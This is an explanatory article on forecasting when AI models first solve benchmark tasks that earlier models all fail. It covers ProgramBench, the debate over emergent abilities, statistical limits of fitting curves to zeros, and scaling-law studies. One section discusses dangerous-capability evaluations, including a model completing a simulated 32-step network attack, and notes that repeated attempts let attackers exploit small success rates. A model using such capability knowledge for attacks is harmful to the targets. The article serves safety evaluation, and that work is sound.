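# Predicting when AI models will first succeed at tasks that earlier and smaller models always fail

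## What is being predicted, and what a score of zero means

AI developers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On the hardest benchmarks, every model may score zero or no better than chance. Forecasting first success means using the results of those failing models to estimate when a stronger one will succeed. Ordinary trend-fitting is little help because the scores contain no trend, and they look the same whether the next model is about to succeed or is far from it.

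*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) shows the difficulty. It tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on rebuilding 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the media converter FFmpeg. For each task, the model received the compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. A model solves a task only if its program passes every hidden test, and the median task has 770 tests. No model solved any task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. No OpenAI or Google model reached 95% on any task.

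Within a week of these results, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It scored 0.5%, or one task in 200, on the public leaderboard, ProgramBench's *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026). The earlier results would have misled a developer trying to predict this, because extending the nine scores gives another zero and the near misses suggested that an Anthropic model would succeed first. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, had solved no tasks and had no near misses.

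GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% on its two higher settings for reasoning effort but zero at the default setting. A zero therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model. It depends particularly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues had run every model at its vendor's default settings, and GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls per task, compared with 93 for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the original zeros may have come from short runs as much as from weak models.

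### Terms

The *floor* of a test is the lowest score it gives. ProgramBench has a floor of zero, like most open-ended tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, since a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right. *First success* is the first time any model solves a given task or scores above the floor on a benchmark.

A model's *success probability* on a task is the chance that one attempt solves it. This probability depends on the model and the test conditions, but the measured score also depends on luck. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries on average will usually score zero on a single try. Many testers allow several attempts and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, 12 models solved an average of 7.4% of the hard tasks with one attempt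 (pass@1) and 10.2% with four (pass@4).

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is the average, over a large body of text, of a penalty of −ln q for each piece, where q is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when q is one half and 2.3 when q is one tenth.

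A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. In the simplest version, the loss L falls as a power of the compute C, L = aC^(−b), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If b = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. To fit such a formula cleanly, researchers train a *model ladder*, a series of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe, so that little besides scale differs between them. An early ladder is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes, from well under 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion.

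A *downstream score* is a model's result on a task or benchmark, as distinct from its pretraining loss. The score cannot drop below the floor or exceed 100%, so a straight line describes it poorly. Forecasters often fit a *sigmoid* instead, an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, rises, then flattens near its maximum. The standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is 0.7% at x = −5, 50% at x = 0 and 99.3% at x = 5. The *lift-off point* is the amount of training compute, or the pretraining loss, at which scores first rise clearly above the floor. Many papers call it the point of emergence.

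### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Someone forecasting ProgramBench results in early May 2026 could have been predicting any of three things. The first is whether the next model will score above the floor. The second is the training compute, pretraining loss, or date at which lift-off happens. The third is how high a given model will score, for example what share of the 200 tasks it will solve.

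A simple formula keeps these apart. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe a downstream score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor, E is the loss at the lift-off point and A sets how steeply scores climb afterwards. As long as L is larger than E, the score stays at B. Take a multiple-choice test with B = 25%, E = 2.0 and A = 50 points per unit of loss. Models with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 all score 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 30%. To say where lift-off happens, a forecaster needs E. To say whether the next model will leave the floor, it is enough to know on which side of E its loss will fall. Predicting its actual score requires A as well, and the scores of the three weaker models carry no information about A at all.

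To predict the date of lift-off, a forecaster must also guess when somebody will train a model that reaches the required loss or compute. A forecast can therefore get the required compute right and still be off by a year on the date.

Most published accuracy figures are for predictions of how high a model will score, usually on a benchmark where weaker models already score above chance. Snell and colleagues write that highly accurate predictions are possible once existing models have passed that point and are improving smoothly. They call any prediction made while every existing model is still at chance an unsolved challenge, which they tried to address by fine-tuning the weaker models. So a small average error in a hold-out test (where researchers fit a curve to weaker models and check it against stronger ones) is weak evidence that the same curve can predict when a model will first succeed.

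A forecast can do well on the usual measure of error and still be wrong about whether a model will solve any tasks. A forecaster who predicted 0% for GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench would have missed its score by half a percentage point, which is excellent for a score prediction, even though the model solved at least one task.

### How a nonzero success probability produces a zero

Let p be a model's success probability on one task. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of seeing at least one success is

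1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail. A hundred attempts give about a 10% chance of seeing a success, so about nine in ten testers who stop there would report zero. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Researchers can use the formula to find the largest p consistent with a run of failures, or measure very small values of p directly by sampling a huge number of attempts, but both methods need far more attempts than most benchmarks include.

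The same arithmetic applies across a benchmark's tasks. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each of 200 tasks has an expected score of 0.5%, but it would score zero in 37% of runs through the benchmark. Two identical models could therefore appear on a leaderboard with scores of 0% and 0.5%. Luck is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's result, because Lieret reports that both of its higher settings solved the task, one with a program in C and the other in Python.

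Results from strong recent agents also rest on few attempts. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) is a benchmark of 48 computer science tasks. In each task, a paper's contribution has been deleted from its code, and an agent must match or beat the deleted work. Twelve agents attempted each task once. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 58% of the tasks, but all twelve agents failed the same 16. If every agent had a 5% chance of passing one of those tasks, all twelve would still fail it 54% of the time. Some of the 16 may well be beyond every agent tested, but the results do not show which.

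The formula needs the probability p for one model on one task, and using an average instead gives misleading results. If every model in *SWE-Nexus* had a 7.4% chance on every hard task, four attempts would have solved about 26% of them. They actually solved 10.2%, because models succeeded on some tasks in nearly every attempt and on most tasks in almost none. Extra attempts can reveal a small p, but they don't help when p is effectively zero.

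Partial credit also doesn't establish how close a model is to completing a task. ProgramBench does not rank models by the average share of tests passed, because every task includes trivial tests, such as whether the program responds to a request for help. Its largest tasks have almost 15,000 tests, so a program that passes 99% can still fail more than a hundred. A task may also be defective, so that no model could ever pass it. Yang and colleagues audited ProgramBench's 200 tasks and found no test that relied on a command missing from the program's documentation. The original programs also pass all the tests, which shows that a solution exists, but not that an agent could discover every behaviour the tests cover.

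### Where the idea of emergence came from

The modern argument began when Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, that developers could predict a model's loss from its scale very precisely but had little idea which specific things it would be able to do. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what the model has learned to predict, and performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

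A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scale and then rose well above it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores began to rise at about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP, while those of Google's LaMDA began to rise at 10^23, five times as much. The compute at which scores start to rise therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

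Wei and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true almost by definition if the only evidence is a flat line of scores, but smaller models may contain other usable evidence, and most of the later research has looked for it. Wei and colleagues found a hint of such evidence themselves. On six tasks where small models scored near the floor, the loss on the correct answers was already falling with scale. They added that this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

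Their best historical case is GPT-3's performance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3, so the zero (here, a score at chance) turned out to be a matter of scale rather than a limit of the method.

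Researchers still dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the choice of metric, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a section on whether emergent abilities exist at all. Strict all-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a sudden jump. But in some settings the loss is flat too. For *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained small models on ten problems such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, the loss improved slowly or barely at all over a wide range of compute, then dropped fast. During the slow phase, the models were already forming internal representations of useful intermediate results, such as the carry digit in addition. Erasing the carry from a trained model's internal state raised its loss on 16-bit addition from almost zero to about 0.03. The models were tiny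 and each learned a single task, so the finding may not apply to large language models. But it does mean that a flat loss, like a flat score, doesn't prove that nothing is changing.

### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Ganguli and colleagues saw abrupt gains as a safety problem because a harmful ability could appear in a large model when tests of smaller ones had shown no sign of it. A developer who says that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack is usually relying on the model's failed attempts. If the developer says the same about the next model, they are also forecasting that it will not be the first to succeed, even if no one has written that forecast down.

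Cyberattack tests show how quickly such a claim can become outdated. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sets models hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, succeeds at them 73% of the time. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The step counts gave some warning that a model might soon complete the attack, which the count of completed attacks did not, but an average of 16 steps was not enough to predict that the next model would finish in 3 of 10 attempts. Scores were also still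 rising at the test's limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), so the weaker models' failures were established only up to that limit.

Ten attempts are enough to notice a success probability of 30%, but not one of 3%. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 74% of the time, and the testers would record a zero. An attacker who could try a hundred times with that model, at little cost and without alerting the target, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

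## Theory: why a run of zeros barely constrains a fitted curve

Forecasters often model a task's success probability p as a sigmoid in the logarithm of training compute. With x for the base-10 logarithm of compute, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time, and the slope s sets how fast success rises. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s(x − m)

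The left side is the *logit* of p, the logarithm of its odds. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, −2.2 for 10% and −4.6 for 1%. On this scale the sigmoid is a straight line that rises by s logits for every tenfold increase in compute, so two points determine it. If one model succeeds 2% of the time at 10^22 FLOP and another succeeds 10% of the time at 10^23, the slope is 1.7 and the midpoint is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

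The logit of zero is minus infinity, so a score of zero gives no such point, only an upper bound on the success probability p. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, stresses that a run of failures can support the claim that p is below some small number, but never that p is zero. After n failures, the standard 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% for 100 failures.

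For any assumed slope, that ceiling implies an earliest possible midpoint. Suppose the strongest model so far used 10^22 FLOP and failed 100 times. The midpoint is then above about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if the slope is 6, and above about 3 × 10^25 if the slope is 1. The failures don't put an upper limit on the midpoint. It could be at 10^30 FLOP, or the task could be impossible.

Multiple-choice tests put an even looser upper bound on a model's true success rate. If a test has 100 questions and guessing scores 25% on average, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish it from a model whose true score is 26%.

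### Three zeros and three forecasts

For example, a forecaster might have three models, trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, that each failed all of 100 independent attempts at a task, and want to predict how a model trained with 10^23 FLOP will do. In this example, the true success probability at 10^22 FLOP is 1%, well under the 3% ceiling, and the slope could be 1, 3 or 6 logits per tenfold increase in compute.

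With a slope of 3, each tenfold cut in compute divides the odds of success by e^3, or about 20. The odds are 1 to 99 at 10^22, so the success probability is 0.05% at 10^21 and 0.0025% at 10^20. The likelihood of this curve, meaning the probability it gives to the results the testers actually saw, is

0.99^100 × 0.9995^100 × 0.999975^100 ≈ 0.35

In the other direction, multiplying the odds by 20 gives a success probability of 17% at 10^23. The same steps for the other slopes give:

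| Slope (logits per tenfold compute) | Success at 10^21 | Likelihood of the three zeros | Midpoint (FLOP) | Forecast at 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.22 | 4 × 10^26 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.35 | 3 × 10^23 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.0025% | 0.37 | 6 × 10^22 | 80% |

The steepest curve fits the zeros best. All three curves agree at 10^22, and the steepest falls fastest below that, so it makes failures by the two weaker models most likely. However, the zeros are only 1.7 times as likely under the steepest curve as under the shallowest. For comparison, a single heads is twice as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one. Despite this small difference in fit, the curves' forecasts at 10^23 differ by a factor of 30.

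The 1% was an assumption, and without it the possible predictions vary even more. A curve with a slope of 100 and a midpoint at 10^22.1 FLOP has a likelihood of 0.995 and predicts near-certain success at 10^23. A curve with a slope of 3 and a midpoint at 10^30 has a likelihood of almost exactly 1 and predicts less than one success in a billion attempts. Both fit better than any curve in the table. A prediction interval would have to cover the predictions of all the curves that fit about this well.

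Extra testing does little to narrow the forecast. With a slope of 3, another hundred failures from a model at 10^19 FLOP would change the likelihood by about 0.01%. Extending the test at 10^22 FLOP to 1,000 failures lowers the ceiling on the success rate there to 0.3%, but starting from that ceiling, the predicted success rate at 10^23 FLOP is still 0.8% with a slope of 1 and 55% with a slope of 6.

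Statisticians call this problem *separation*. It occurs when a line divides all the failures from all the successes, or when there are no successes. The best-fitting sigmoid then has at least one infinite coefficient. A large data set does not prevent this. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) includes an example of it with about 5.5 million observations, in a closely related model.

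Separation can occur even when the data include successes. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (Eck and Geyer, 2018) gives an example with four failures at x = 10 to 40 and four successes at x = 60 to 90. The best fit jumps from zero to one between 40 and 60, but the data do not determine where. Eck and Geyer warn that most statistical software gives invalid results in such cases and checks for the problem poorly or not at all.

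The usual remedy, which Chang also recommends, is to penalize large coefficients or put a prior distribution on the coefficients. This makes the estimates finite, but the forecast then depends largely on the penalty or prior. In the example above, if the forecaster measures log compute from its average, a standard penalty on squared coefficients gives a slope of exactly zero. The fitted curve is then flat and predicts that the next model will fail as often as the last one. The flatness comes from the penalty, since a steep curve would fit the zeros just as well.

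### What a few successes add

Suppose a fourth model, trained with 10^22.5 FLOP (about 3 × 10^22), succeeds 3 times in 100. If curves with the same three slopes pass through 3% at that point, the forecasts for 10^23 FLOP become 5%, 12% and 38%, instead of 3%, 17% and 80%.

The old zeros also become more informative. Their likelihood is now 0.06 under the slope of 1, 0.48 under the slope of 3 and 0.86 under the slope of 6, so they are 14 times less likely under the shallowest curve than under the steepest. The shallowest curve through 3% gives the model at 10^22 a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, so it should probably have succeeded once or twice in its 100 attempts.

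The data still set no upper limit on the slope. A slope of 20 through the same point fits the zeros almost perfectly and predicts a success rate above 99% for the model at 10^23. Setting an upper limit requires a second model with at least one success. The point itself is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for 3 successes in 100 attempts is 0.6% to 8.5%. This fits David Owen's finding, from a comparison of many model families, that forecasts need some prior progress to work from.

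Even clear early growth leaves the later curve uncertain. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies S-curves in areas such as epidemics and oil production. Early data constrain the initial growth rate well but barely constrain when growth will slow. The paper constructs curves with maximum values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that coincide exactly until the lowest one nears its maximum, so even unlimited noiseless measurements could not distinguish them before then.

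Benchmarks have a known maximum of 100%, so the fit has one fewer unknown. It still assumes a standard sigmoid, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing a simple formula can produce false certainty. In one of their simulations, two epidemics with different parameters had the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged strongly. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can mislead in a similar way, because the first successes come from the easy tasks and may reveal little about the hard ones.

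### Tasks with many steps

A long flat stretch doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the model completes each one independently with probability q. Its chance of completing the task is q^10, which is 0.1% when q is 50%, 11% when q is 80%, and 35% when q is 90%. A model with a q of 50% would usually score zero in 100 attempts, even though it gets half the steps right.

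If testers can score the steps separately, they can watch q rise while the task score is still zero. Turning q into a forecast for the whole task is harder, because real steps are not independent. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 programming requests in which an agent builds on its own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps. If the steps were independent, that would imply a solve rate of about 1% for a chain of the median length, eight steps, but the model's solve rate was 18.5%.

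Across all the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a success and 14.1% of the time after a failure. Successes therefore cluster in the same attempts, which makes a complete run much more common than the average step score suggests. Differences in difficulty between projects have the same effect. A forecaster who raised the average step score to the eighth power would have expected the first complete solution too late, which for a dangerous task is worse than expecting it too early.

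### Exact-match scoring

The same arithmetic applies to a short answer that a benchmark marks right only if every character matches. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with scale. If the loss on each token of an answer is L, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L) and gets a k-token answer right with probability of about e^(−kL).

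If the per-token loss on a five-token answer halves from one model to the next, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the exact-match score rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%. On a 100-question test, the first model would almost always score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to test sets too small to detect low scores and to having too few large models to show the shape of the rise.

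"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump at the largest model, but the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at most 5 of 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. The paper also produced artificial jumps in image models by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

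Under exact matching, the success probability is small but not zero, so enough sampling will reveal it. But a score with a cutoff can be exactly zero until the underlying quantity crosses the cutoff. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that such a score can jump from 0 to 1 even if every underlying improvement is arbitrarily small. No number of repeated attempts would reveal that jump in advance, so the tester needs to measure the underlying quantity itself.

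### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reported cases of emergent abilities were probably artefacts, without claiming that language models cannot have such abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with cases that persisted under a different metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and on its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until that point.

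Part of the dispute concerns the Brier score, a continuous measure that adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared under this measure. Du and colleagues answered that the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the disputed tasks, but they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

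Snell and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA under a probability-based metric. All these tests are multiple choice, so part of each jump may come from learning to answer in the required format. That would limit how far the result applies to open-ended tasks.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that does not fully support either side. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in its training data and one that mostly could not. The split remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a single series of increasingly large models could jump from one group to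 the other.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after they reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. If large training runs behave the same way, the worked example above gave the zeros too much weight. Its 300 attempts came from only three training runs, and more attempts with the same model cannot show whether another run of the same size would have succeeded.

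The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and not others. Settling the dispute would not be enough for many forecasts because, as Snell and colleagues point out, the result people care about is often all-or-nothing. An attacker either gets into a network or does not, and a program that is one character away from compiling does not run. A smooth metric helps predict such results only if the forecaster knows how scores on it relate to complete successes, and weaker models with no complete successes provide no examples of that relationship.

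### Breaks beyond the data

So far the curve has kept one form throughout, but the form itself may change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly into one curve. With a single change, or break, their formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute (not its logarithm) or the amount of training data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness before the break. The break happens at d, c₁ is the change in steepness there, and f sets how gradual that change is, with a smaller f giving a sharper break. For a curve that starts at the floor, c₀ is zero.

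When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, so c₁, d and f have almost no effect on the data. The smaller f is, the closer the bracket is to 1. For an error rate that starts at 100% and can fall to zero, with c₁ = 2 and f = 0.5, a model at one tenth of the break succeeds 1% of the time, which a few hundred attempts would probably reveal. If f = 0.1, the same model succeeds about twice in 100 billion attempts, even though both curves reach 99% success at ten times the break.

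Caballero and colleagues measured this limit by training a very small model on four-digit addition with different numbers of examples, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each data set size. The break came at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve accurately only with results that extended to at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs, they needed data up to 415 examples, practically at the break. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

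On a standard set of scaling results, their formula extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, far ahead of older formulas. Most of their fits, however, use data from around a break. These fits show that a flexible curve can follow a change that has begun to appear in the data, which is much easier than predicting one from a flat line.

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their account, in which a single power law holds throughout and the metric creates the jump, with that of Caballero and colleagues, who treat the change in the curve as real. A row of zeros is consistent with both. If models are improving steadily but the metric doesn't show it, a forecaster can recover the trend by scoring the same models more finely or sampling them more often. But if a sharp break is still ahead, finer scoring of the same quantity would only measure the flat part of the curve more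 precisely.

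## Controlled studies of where the link between scale and score breaks

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as developers add compute, while benchmark scores often move irregularly or not at all. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring multiple-choice tests at which the smooth trend disappears. Their group includes the three researchers who in 2023 had attributed many apparent jumps in performance to the choice of metric. The 2024 study used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most families included several model sizes or several checkpoints (copies saved during training), so each question had scores at many levels of compute.

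The usual scoring starts with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer out of everything it could write next. Exponentiating gives the probability itself. The tester then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options to get the right answer's share. If the right answer has the largest share, the model is marked correct.

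For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well the score at each step tracked compute within a model family. They used several correlation measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if more compute always comes with a higher score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. When the score was the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of questions were above 0.75. Scoring by accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

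Most of the damage therefore happens when the wrong answers enter the calculation. An invented question with four options shows how:

| Model | Right answer | Leading wrong answer | Other two, each | Right answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 25% | 0 |
| Medium | 3% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 0 |
| Large, case A | 9% | 8% | 1.5% | 45% | 1 |
| Large, case B | 9% | 15% | 1.5% | 33% | 0 |

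The right answer's probability triples at each step, so a forecaster who extended the trend would correctly predict 9% for the large model. But they still wouldn't know whether the model would answer correctly, because the leading wrong answer could have a probability of 8% or 15%. With four options, the model always chooses the right answer if it has more than half of the total probability, and never does if it has less than a quarter. Between those limits, the result also depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers.

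Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 9% on each of two questions. If the leading wrong answer has a probability of 7% on both, the model scores 100%. If it has 4% on one and 10% on the other, the average is still 7%, but the model scores 50%. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers separately for each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think this is possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether it could be extrapolated accurately.

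The Brier score, a smoother metric, did not help either. It also depends on the wrong answers, and its correlation with compute was about as weak as the share's. So a metric can make a jump disappear without making the score easier to predict.

These results favour recording the log-likelihood of the right answer as well as the score when only a single small model is available. The study measured correlations among existing models and did not test predictions for larger ones, so it does not show that log-likelihood would have predicted the scale at which models first succeed at any particular task.

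### Open-ended tasks

This account covers only multiple-choice tests. An open-ended task has no listed wrong answers to compete with the right one, so a score of zero on such a task needs another explanation, such as the model having to get every one of many steps right.

The first stage of the scoring does carry over. Testers can measure how much probability a model gives a reference answer, even if the model never produces a correct answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) applied this to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia questions and programming exercises (HumanEval), on which small and medium models score close to the lowest possible score. The loss on the reference answers followed a single curve when plotted against the models' general loss on held-out text, across different model sizes and ways of stretching a limited supply of training data.

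This gives a forecaster a trend where accuracy has none, but it doesn't show where on that trend models start to succeed. The reference answer is also only one of many acceptable answers. A model that gives each token of a 200-token reference program a probability of 90% will reproduce that exact program less than once in a billion attempts, but it may still regularly solve the exercise with different code.

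### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

Even where models score above the floor, regular trends are less common than the best-known scaling plots suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. They plotted scores against loss on held-out text and found that a simple transformation, such as taking an exponential of the loss, made the relationship linear for 18 tasks (39%). They called these tasks predictable.

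They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In inverse scaling, scores get worse as the loss improves. Scores on nonmonotonic tasks change direction as the loss improves, and scores on noisy tasks improve but with large scatter. Trendless tasks show no relationship between loss and score, and scores on breakthrough tasks follow a sigmoid.

First success is hard to predict because a breakthrough task looks just like a trendless one until its scores start to rise. Someone with only the weaker models could not tell which group a task belonged to. The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve after the results were in, not the share that could be forecast. A sigmoid could also forecast well once scores have begun to climb. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic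 conclusion with a formula that predicts accuracy directly from compute, fitted to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance.

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on the text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama, and changed only the text used to measure loss, so the models and their task scores stayed the same. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text and clearly different curves when it was measured on code. A likely reason is that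 RedPajama includes far more code than C4, so its models have a lower loss on code without being any better at conversation.

A lift-off point expressed as a loss is therefore specific to the mixture of training data and the validation text. Du and colleagues' figure of about 2.2 for MMLU, for instance, may not apply to a developer who uses a different mixture or text.

The test set-up also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre's group and Magnusson's group on the ten tasks they shared, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in Magnusson's. The two groups used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's software offered fewer answer options, which also raises the score expected from random guessing. MMLU scores improved in both sets of results, but the shape of the trend and the amount of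 noise differed.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend but Magnusson's did not, because Magnusson's covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. Testing errors can also produce misleading curves. Lourie and colleagues left SIQA, one of the ten shared tasks, out of their analysis because a version of the testing software had contained the wrong answer key.

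In the published version, Lourie and colleagues warn that a better formula cannot remove changes of this kind. If a score rises under one set of conditions and falls under another, no curve fitted to the first will predict the second. They limit this conclusion to current practice, which they compare to the time when neural networks were notoriously hard to train, before better methods solved that problem.

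*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and others, finds that current practice tests small models with too few combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer chooses before training). The researchers trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many different combinations. The usual scaling law for pretraining loss was not visible with 4 or 16 combinations per model size. It appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

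A single small model that fails a task may therefore be a badly tuned example of its size. But careful tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. In their 2026 paper, they still consider direct prediction of task scores unreliable and recommend small experiments mainly for comparing model designs trained on the same data.

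### Training runs that differ only by chance

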